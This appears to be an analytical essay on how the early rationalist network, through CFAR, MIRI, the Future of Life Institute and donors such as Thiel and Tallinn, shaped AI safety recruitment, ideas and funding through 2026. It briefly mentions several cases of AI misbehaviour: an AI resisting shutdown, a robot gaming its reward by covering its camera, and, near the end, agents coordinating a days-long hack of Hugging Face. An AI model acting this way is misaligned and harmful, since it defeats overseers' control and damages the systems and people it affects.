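Tegmark has called CFAR "instrumental in the birth" of the institute. Krakovna guesses that without the rationality community, the institute would probably not have taken the form it did and the January 2015 conference might not have happened. Babcock guesses that without CFAR, there would have been no Citadel in 2013. But Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk a year before his workshop, and he already knew Tegmark and Aguirre. Krakovna also thinks some of the founders would have started another project with the same aim. The community's clearest contribution was keen volunteers,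 who enabled a group with almost no staff to organise a major conference within ten months.

Musk had worried about AI since his lunch with Hassabis, so he might also have given money to something similar without the conference. Each uncertain step reduces the credit due to the workshops. If there was an even chance that Citadel depended on CFAR, an even chance that the conference depended on Citadel, and an even chance that Musk's gift depended on the conference, then CFAR had a one in eight chance of making the difference, which is worth $1.25 million of the $10 million on average. These probabilities are invented, and Tallinn and the Tegmarks' own workshop may have mattered independently of Citadel. Even a one in eight chance would have been a good return for an organisation then spending less than $1 million a year.

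### How the institute reviewed CFAR's grant

Some of the new money soon went back to CFAR. On 1 July 2015 the institute recommended the $111,757 grant for a CFAR workshop. Salamon proposed to train 45 of the most promising AI students in 2016 and then keep in touch with them. That is about $2,480 a student, much less than CFAR's usual $3,900. But four of the institute's five founders were CFAR alumni, and one of them, Tallinn, has also donated to CFAR, so it matters who judged the application.

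The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) sets out a two-stage competition. Applicants sent in a short summary, a draft budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel chosen by the institute screened these and invited some applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them. The judges had to estimate how much good each project would do per dollar. Their criteria included the project's originality, its chance of success and the qualifications of the people involved.

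Almost 300 teams applied and 37 succeeded, or about one in eight. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) called the review "grueling". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), the first-round reviewers were mostly professors, with some industry experts, and the institute keeps reviewers' names confidential.

CFAR therefore had to win a real competition with outside judges, but the confidentiality prevents anyone else from checking whether any of the judges had ties to CFAR. The institute promised a review like those of the major American science agencies, which normally bar reviewers from judging proposals by their close colleagues, but neither its call for proposals nor its answers to applicants' questions set out such a rule. It is also unclear whether Tallinn or the Tegmarks had any say over CFAR's application.

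The best outside view of this round comes from Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to the roughly $6 million of Musk's money available. Its staff attended the June meeting, and one of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the panel. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or existing AI safety groups. It was less happy with the institute's description of the first-round proposals, which had led it to expect far more very strong ones than there were.

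Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* adds that some applicants had been concerned about who was on the panel. Open Philanthropy expected the CFAR grant and an $88,050 grant for SPARC, the summer camp for high-school students, to be valuable. By then, however, it was funding both programmes itself, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had applied for the SPARC grant, was one of its technical advisers.

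CFAR, SPARC and MIRI together received about $450,000, or 6 per cent of the $7.1 million awarded. *July 2015 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2015) announced that MIRI's share was $250,000 over three years. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a policy research centre proposed by Nick Bostrom, an early contributor to Overcoming Bias. With that grant included, people with long-standing ties to the rationalists received more than a quarter of the money. That is a large share, but nobody else had worked on the subject for as long, and most of the winning teams came from ordinary university departments.

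The workshop's results are unclear. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, describes the plan but reports no outcome. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* raises the possibility that the grant paid for a programme CFAR ran for MIRI in July 2015. This is very unlikely because the Future of Life Institute paid out its first grants on 1 September, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015), and CFAR says MIRI funded the July programme.

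### Recruits for MIRI

The July programme was the MIRI Summer Fellows programme, a free three-week course meant to prepare mathematicians and computer scientists for research on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. MIRI had only three research fellows at the time, including Yudkowsky. One week into the programme, MIRI wrote in *An Astounding Year* (2015) that it hoped to loosen its "talent bottleneck" and expected to hire a few of the participants.

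One participant, Scott Garrabrant, was a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles. He had a year of his doctorate left and was choosing between MIRI and a university research post. After the programme he finished the doctorate in five months, and he joined MIRI in December. Another participant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, was studying logic at Berkeley and had assumed that he needed several more years of training before he could contribute. He began helping Garrabrant instead. MIRI and CFAR repeated the programme every summer until at least 2019.

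MIRI also gained people from CFAR's ordinary workshops. Benya Fallenstein had worked with MIRI while studying in Vienna but felt unable to leave her doctorate for a job there, and couldn't explain why. After a workshop in July 2013, a CFAR staff member helped her identify the problems, partly through goal factoring. She found that they could be solved, and joined MIRI in March 2014.

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, says Fallenstein did more than anyone to create its research culture, and that without her he would have taken at least a couple of years longer to get involved. CFAR may therefore have affected MIRI's choice of leader through one conversation about Fallenstein's career. MIRI also recruited Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, according to MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

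Three of the researchers estimated what would have happened without CFAR:

| Researcher | Contact with CFAR | Joined MIRI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | Workshop in 2012 | March 2015 | CFAR's existence raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 to about 60 per cent |
| Jessica Taylor | Workshop in January 2015 | August 2015 | A 10 to 50 per cent chance that she would never have joined; otherwise she would have joined later |
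| Scott Garrabrant | Summer Fellows programme in July 2015 | December 2015 | He would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken a university post |

Soares thought that CFAR had made MIRI's staff more effective, and estimated that this accounted for 5 to 10 per cent of MIRI's research output. One of his examples was double crux, which he believed had helped the researchers work together.

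### How many extra researchers?

LaVictoire's figures imply a 50 per cent chance that he joined MIRI because of CFAR, assuming that CFAR put off nobody who would otherwise have joined. The figures give a 30 per cent chance of joining without CFAR and a 60 per cent chance with it. Of ten people in his position, three would join without CFAR and six would join with it, so half of those six would be there because of CFAR. The difference between the two percentages, 0.3 of an extra researcher, would be the right estimate for someone whose decision was still unknown, but LaVictoire did join.

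Taylor's estimate already takes into account that she joined, so it adds between 0.1 and 0.5 of a researcher. Garrabrant gave no probability that a university post would have kept him away from MIRI. If that probability was between 10 and 30 per cent, the three cases add up to between 0.7 and 1.3 researchers, which means CFAR gave MIRI about one extra researcher out of these three.

It also brought people in sooner. By the start of January 2017, the three had worked at MIRI for a total of 52 months:

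| Researcher | Months at MIRI | Extra months due to CFAR |
|---|---|---|
| LaVictoire | 22 | 11 |
| Taylor | 17 | 2 to 9 |
| Garrabrant | 13 | 7 to 8 |
| Total | 52 | About 19 to 28 |

Most of Garrabrant's figure comes from the half-year delay he expected. Taylor also expected a delay but didn't say how long, so her figure is probably too low. On these estimates, CFAR had given MIRI roughly two years of one person's research by then.

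This matters more at MIRI, which had only six research fellows in January 2017, than it would at a large company. Soares's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent of its output equals the work of another 0.3 to 0.6 of a researcher, which brings the total to between one and two. Taylor put her own improvement at 15 to 20 per cent, so CFAR was responsible for 13 to 17 per cent of what she produced, rather more than Soares's average.

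These sums also depend on Soares's judgement that MIRI was so short of suitable people between 2013 and 2016 that it could not have replaced a lost recruit. If a candidate nearly as good had been available, CFAR's contribution would have been only the difference between the two.

The gain to AI safety as a whole was also smaller than the gain to MIRI. Taylor's alternative was machine learning research at Google, where she hoped to have some influence on safety. Since the most capable AI systems came from large companies like Google, it isn't obvious that she did more good at MIRI. But Soares guessed that MIRI would have had no machine learning research programme without her.

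Garrabrant's case shows how much the value of recruitment depends on the quality of the recruit. He was mainly responsible for MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Standard probability theory assumes that people already know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, so it doesn't allow for someone being 90 per cent sure that a large number is prime before checking it. Soares considered logical induction MIRI's most important result in five years. Garrabrant's best guess was that he would have come to MIRI without CFAR, but that CFAR brought the work forward by about six months.

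### Reasons to doubt the estimates

People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. LaVictoire admitted that he was estimating with hindsight and didn't expect to be especially accurate. His workshop had been more than four years earlier, and he had since joined a group of colleagues who mostly thought well of CFAR. Someone in that position may give too much weight to a few memorable days and too little to the interests that led him to attend.

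CFAR also had about 900 workshop alumni to choose from by mid-2017, and it picked the thirteen in the case studies because they were doing work it considered relevant to existential risk. Some alumni would have ended up in such jobs even if workshops had no effect on careers, because CFAR attracted people who already cared about AI. A few of them would probably have credited a workshop anyway.

Just as importantly, CFAR's case studies did not include anyone who lost interest in AI safety after a workshop, or who took up the work and burned out, as the man Salamon calls Bob did. CFAR would have learned more by following everyone who applied to the Summer Fellows programme. If the applicants it narrowly accepted were much more likely than those it narrowly rejected to be working on AI safety two years later, the programme would be the most likely reason.

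Several of the thirteen didn't think the classes were the main influence. Ben Hoffman, who wrote about effective altruism and AI risk, credited CFAR with about 20 per cent of the changes in his thinking that led to this work, and the wider rationality community with another 40 per cent. At a workshop, Peter McIntyre, an Australian medical student, met people who were organising effective altruism conferences. He ran one in Melbourne, which led to several job offers, and he ended up at the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Workshops may have mattered mostly as places to meet people, in which case a conference or a good meetup might have done nearly as much for less money.

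Before moving to direct work, several alumni were "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate part of the salary. Alexei Andreev worked at Google and gave mainly to MIRI. Stephanie Zolayvar, also at Google, gave mostly to charities that help the world's poorest people. Their career changes presumably also reduced donations to these charities, so the change was worthwhile only if the new work did more good than the money would have.

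Andreev and Zolayvar's new project was Arbital, which Yudkowsky conceived in 2014 and Andreev began building the next year. It was meant to be a successor to Wikipedia that explained difficult subjects, including AI safety, in an order suited to what each reader already knew. By spring 2016 it had a team of four, all CFAR alumni, and that summer it raised $300,000 from investors. It attracted only about a dozen regular writers. The team explained in *What’s up with Arbital?* that it couldn't find enough people willing to spend the time writing good explanations of mathematics. It then tried to improve online debate instead, but that didn't work either. Two of the four left in early 2017, and Andreev, who was burned out, gave up the project by the end of the year. The LessWrong team and MIRI later moved the public material to LessWrong, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

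CFAR published its case studies in January 2017, when it still thought Arbital could have a substantial effect on public debate. Krakovna had already joined DeepMind's safety team, after meeting the company's leaders through the Puerto Rico conference. A new job is easy to count, but its value may take years to become clear, and by then the person may have left. It is unclear where most of the thirteen work in 2026.

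### Open Philanthropy's bet on CFAR

In July 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,035,000 to CFAR over two years, more than CFAR had spent in 2015. Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in finding people for effective altruist causes, especially work on the risks of AI. It thought CFAR had already had some success at this, citing the Future of Life Institute, MIRI's new recruits and Wave, a company that made it cheaper to send money abroad.

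This evidence was thin. In the case of the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy relied on conversations with CFAR and comments by Tegmark, who also supplied the praise in CFAR's case studies. Open Philanthropy's document and the case studies therefore both depend partly on Tegmark, even though they seem to support each other.

Open Philanthropy judged CFAR's management and operations "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees" and thought they had improved little in two years, with the possible exception of the Summer Fellows programme. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning, when the field needed more people with that background.

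Open Philanthropy nevertheless treated CFAR's poor management as a reason to give money. CFAR said it could fix many of its problems if it had the funds, and its last winter fundraiser had left it with very small reserves. About 70 per cent of the grant, $720,000, was for improvements such as higher salaries, an executive assistant, someone to handle operations and outside accountants. Another $100,000 was for workshop scholarships, $120,000 for a European version of SPARC, and $95,000 for half of a new employee's pay. Funding the improvements was reasonable for an organisation whose leaders had been earning little and doing much of the sales work themselves, though money was less likely to help if the weakness was in the leaders' judgement.

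One of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant was its guess that helping MIRI find researchers might be quite valuable. Before publishing its reasons, it finished its own evaluation of MIRI, which left it with "a substantially lower estimate" of that value, though it was still very unsure.

The counterfactual estimates suggest that CFAR gave MIRI the equivalent of one or two researchers, but if MIRI's research was of little use, so were the extra researchers. Open Philanthropy may later have changed its mind again, since it made its much larger grant to MIRI in 2017, the year after Garrabrant and his colleagues released their paper on logical induction.

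The grant also gave CFAR a reason to present its alumni in a good light. When deciding whether to renew the grant, Open Philanthropy planned to check whether CFAR had published measures of its impact, especially significant changes in alumni's career plans. It also wanted better accounts and regular reports to donors. CFAR published the case studies six months after the grant, partly to meet Open Philanthropy's reasonable request for evidence, but it knew that its largest donor would read them. Open Philanthropy gave CFAR another $1 million for general support in January 2018, two years before the exit grant.

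## How much the networks shaped AI safety

CFAR's workshops probably gave MIRI one or two extra researchers, a small contribution to a field that now receives more than a billion dollars a year. But the people around Thiel, Tallinn and Yudkowsky could also have shaped AI safety by spreading ideas and funding projects.

Each kind of influence needs different evidence, and the influence of ideas is the hardest to trace. A researcher who worries that an AI will resist attempts to switch it off may have got this from Yudkowsky's essays, from a lecture by Stuart Russell or from watching a model do it, so shared vocabulary is weak evidence. Researchers' own accounts of what first persuaded them are better, especially if nobody outside the circle was making the same argument at the time. Showing that the circle influenced people, as with CFAR's alumni, requires evidence of what they would have done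 without it. Funding is the best documented, but a grant changed something only if nobody else would have made it.

### Who connected whom

People can also have influence by linking groups that otherwise have no contact, which sociologists call brokerage. Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that people often hear about jobs from acquaintances, because their close friends mostly know the same things they do. Ronald Burt later called the gap between such groups a structural hole. Someone who bridges it hears news from both sides early and can choose what to pass on.

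The table gives a rough picture of who connected seven organisations from the earlier sections: the Singularity Institute, CFAR, Leverage, MetaMed, DeepMind, the Cambridge centre on existential risk and the Future of Life Institute. It counts a tie if someone founded an organisation, worked for it, funded it, publicly promoted it or helped it find an investor. It leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's much later gift to Leverage.

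| Person | Organisations | Pairs he linked | Pairs none of the other three linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | All except Leverage (6) | 15 | 9 |
| Thiel | Singularity Institute, Leverage, MetaMed, DeepMind (4) | 6 | 3 |
| Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute, CFAR, MetaMed, DeepMind (4) | 6 | 0 |
| Vassar | Singularity Institute, MetaMed (2) | 1 | 0 |

Tallinn linked most of the 21 possible pairs among the seven organisations. He was the only one of the four with ties to the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, which brought in well-known scientists.

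Yudkowsky's count of zero understates his role. Thiel became connected to DeepMind partly because Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders, and Tallinn found the Singularity Institute through Yudkowsky's essays. After a successful introduction, the two sides can talk directly, so a count of finished ties misses the person who introduced them. Vassar, who did much of the institute's outreach, may have made introductions that nobody recorded. The count also weights a blog post about MetaMed the same as a $500,000 investment in it, and omits other brokers such as Salamon and Tegmark.

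### Where the ideas came from

The fear of losing control of machines is much older than this network. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more capable. *Timeline of AI safety* lists many later examples. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the danger at some length in a 2004 book on catastrophes, and MIRI wrote in 2013 that he seemed to have worked independently of "the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition that dominates the topic today". People could therefore reach the same worry on their own, but by MIRI's account few who wrote about it had.

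Nick Bostrom had almost as good a claim as Yudkowsky to have started the AI safety tradition. In 2003 he published the example of an AI that is given only the goal of making paperclips and turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he led at Oxford, opened in 2005. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* reached many readers who had never heard of LessWrong.

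In *The AI Safety Landscape*, Peter (2016), an investor who followed the subject closely, recalled Yudkowsky complaining in about mid-2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on existential risks from AI. Two and a half years later, Peter found it hard to tell one of MIRI's talks from a talk by someone with mainstream AI connections. He thought Bostrom's book had prompted much of the change.

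Bostrom had ties to the network through his writing for Overcoming Bias. But he had a post at Oxford and his own institute, and he would probably have written about superintelligence without Thiel or Tallinn.

Stuart Russell gave the subject a home in computer science. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and that year he and Allan Dafoe wrote that Wiener had stated the central problem clearly in 1960. The same year, six machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the worry into five topics that a graduate student could work on:

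- avoiding harmful side effects;
- stopping a system from exploiting flaws in its reward, as when a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt covers its camera;
- supervising work that people have no time to check fully;
- letting a system explore without doing damage;
- keeping it reliable in situations unlike its training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had ties to the network through Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote it with others. Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy, and Steinhardt had applied for the SPARC summer camp's grant. But both were also machine-learning researchers, so they could present AI safety in terms their colleagues accepted.

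The success of deep learning probably did more than any of these writers to make the subject respectable. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had considered the field "very fringe". Another researcher compared their suspicion to meeting someone who wants to recruit you to a religion, but now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. The new AI systems can explain the timing of this change, but Yudkowsky's main arguments can't, because they had been available online for more than a decade.

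When interest in AI safety grew, the network already had people and organisations in place. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter novel with helping to bring them into the field. These recollections have the same weaknesses as the CFAR alumni's estimates, but they come from a wider group of people.

Early recruits also mattered more because the field was small. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Google DeepMind, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, probably had the second-largest technical safety group at the end of 2016, after MIRI. Several key researchers had recently moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom's institute, bringing what they had learned to companies that would soon lead AI.

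### The field as outsiders describe it

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

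These activities can reinforce one another. A student might read forum posts predicting that powerful AI is close, take career advice from people who believe those predictions, and then enter a competition whose judges post on the same forum. Her work may be excellent, but everyone who assessed it started from similar assumptions. A prize's sponsors also choose its question, which can matter more than who wins.

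*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, a close observation of how a group behaves. It highlights the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. As a remedy, it proposes that researchers share their materials and document attempts to find faults in their work, so that strangers can check claims without having to know who made them.

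This method is good at showing how a community recruits members and reaches agreement, but it can't show how different AI policy would be without the community. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel groups in depth, so their work doesn't establish that AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much broader claim about seven movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an optimistic 1990s movement whose members wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, presents their paper as an answer to why so many people are trying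 to build AGI. Torres says in *TESCREAL* that the race to build AGI emerged from the TESCREAL movement, which has roots in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

Gebru and Torres argue from history by tracing ideas and connections between thinkers and organisations. They have plenty of material in the early network, such as the Singularity Summits. *Timeline of AI safety* also describes the field before 2013 as closely tied to transhumanism.

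The argument is weaker as an explanation of what people do now. Thiel and Yudkowsky both belong to this history, yet Yudkowsky wants a treaty against building superintelligence and Thiel opposes one. A label that covers both is no basis for predicting whether someone will speed AI up or try to ban it. The origin of an idea also doesn't show why a company acts on it, since the prospect of enormous profits would explain the AI race too. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative and describes the beliefs as only loosely connected.

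Both papers appeared in the journal *First Monday*. The editors of its special issue on AI and power blame a different group. In an introduction quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), they argue that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. These industrialists overlap with the rationalists' backers, but their power comes from owning the companies.

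People inside the field accept some of the criticism. The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) most often described existential risk as a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, though some questioned the assumptions behind that scenario. Others raised inequality or the collapse of institutions. They listed insularity and too much reliance on theoretical arguments among the community's mistakes. The sample is too small to represent the whole field, but the experts disagreed more than one would expect from a group with a fixed doctrine.

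A larger study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. It collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords to sort their authors into safety, ethics or a mixture of the two, and mapped who had written papers together. By this measure, 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

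Roytburg and Miller found that the brokers, the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. That is only slightly more than the 53 per cent they found after shuffling the labels at random. Most research networks have a few people who write with many others, and those people will connect almost any two groups. The better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

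The gap is real but partial, since about half of the authors with at least two papers fell into the mixed group. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much safety work appears, and covers a period that begins long after the network's early work. It shows that the two research communities have stayed partly separate, but it can't show that Thiel's or Tallinn's money caused the separation.

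### Who pays now

AI Impacts estimates that organisations trying to reduce existential risk from AI spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some programme of this kind. The figures for companies are very rough, because AI Impacts assumed a cost of $300,000 for each researcher.

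Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026, gives these estimates for the main funders today:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
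| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $32 million | About $93 million |
| Total | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

The 2025 total is more than 300 times what the field spent in 2014. This comparison is rough because one figure counts grants and the other counts spending, and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. Definitions also differ. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $351 million, less than Manifund's figure. Coefficient Giving committed about the same amount in August 2026 alone.

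Governments had no AI safety institutes in 2014, but they now fund some AI safety work. The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million from governments, companies and charities. According to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, and by February the fund was supporting 60 projects in eight countries.

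It is unclear how much AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, and each costs a company $1 million a year, the total would be $300 million before computing costs. Both numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, safety spending is large by the standards of charity and very small relative to the companies' overall spending.

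### How far the old circle still decides

Thiel no longer funds the field. *Timeline of AI safety* lists 2015 as apparently the last year he donated. Tallinn still gives a great deal, but his share of the field's funding has shrunk. In September the Survival and Flourishing Fund published the results of its 2026 main round, recommending 115 grants totalling $63.1 million. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of this, less than 2 per cent of the field's expected total for the year.

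Most of the rest comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also Coefficient Giving's main funders, and he is backing Lightcone Commons, a new fund from the organisation that runs LessWrong. These three funds are therefore less independent than they appear, but they use different judges, so a project that Coefficient turns down may still get Moskovitz's money through one of the others.

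People from the rationalist network of the early 2010s have more influence as judges than as donors. At least five of the fifteen evaluators Lightcone Commons had confirmed by November come from that network: Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz, Scott Alexander, and MIRI's Nate Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of CFAR, sits on the two-person board of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. Together the two funds expect to distribute about $109 million in 2026, or 6 per cent of the total.

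Former members also influence funding through jobs at larger funders, which a total of Thiel's and Tallinn's donations would not include. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute from 2011, now works at Coefficient Giving. He and a colleague recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That is nearly forty times what the whole field spent in 2014. His years of experience are a good reason to employ him, and he doesn't decide alone, since a typical grant at Coefficient needs approval from at least one other person.

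### Did a narrow network fix the priorities?

Critics argue that the field's early history left it worried about the wrong things, or about too few. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that when researchers treat safety as a problem about AGI, they sideline bias, misinformation, privacy and environmental damage. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that the focus on catastrophe has shaped the safety policies of leading AI companies, which wrote them without consulting the communities AI affects. These policies are some of the better evidence that the early community's ideas had influence, because anyone can compare the policies with what that community wrote. But companies may also have had their own reasons for this focus, since a promise about future systems can be easier to keep than one about a product already on sale.

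Defenders of the networks usually argue that nobody else would pay for AI safety work, which is largely right for the years before 2014. GiveWell had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, most academics dismissed the subject, and two organisations did nearly all the work. The sums were also too small to take much from other causes. Had Thiel not supported the institute, he would more likely have funded anti-ageing research or floating cities than studies of biased algorithms.

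From 2015 the defence is much weaker, because Musk, the Leverhulme Trust and Open Philanthropy were all putting money into the field and could have looked for new advisers. To some extent they did, as the outside reviewers of Musk's grants show. But it is easier to rely on people one already knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for his own team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger from the internet, whereas with someone he knows "it's just so much easier". That is sensible for one hire, but when most funders and employers do it, the field keeps selecting people who resemble its founders.

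The early donors did not determine the field's research methods. In 2017 MIRI's mathematical programme was still the largest coherent research project in AI safety, according to AI Impacts, and it placed little emphasis on deep learning. As funding grew, most of the growth went to work on actual neural networks, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying what happens inside them, instead of to MIRI's programme. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that the field has also expanded into governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in response to its critics.

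The early network's main question, how people can keep control of an AI more capable than they are, has lasted much better. Newer funders don't always put it first. The OpenAI Foundation's plans for AI also cover biological threats, cyber attacks and the effects on young people, and the British government's October package had more for protection against biological threats than for the AI Security Institute. But the government also supports research on alignment. It may have inherited that concern from the early community, but recent events would be enough to explain it. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's own agents coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that lasted several days.

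The critics' complaint about neglected harms is stronger now than it was in 2014, because the field has far more money and governments listen to it. A donor may reasonably specialise in catastrophes and leave research on bias or privacy to other funders. But Coefficient Giving expects to supply more than half of the money in Manifund's table this year, so its choices strongly influence what counts as AI safety. In September it invited proposals for new organisations, with funding that could reach $200 million or more for the largest. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out any proposal unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.
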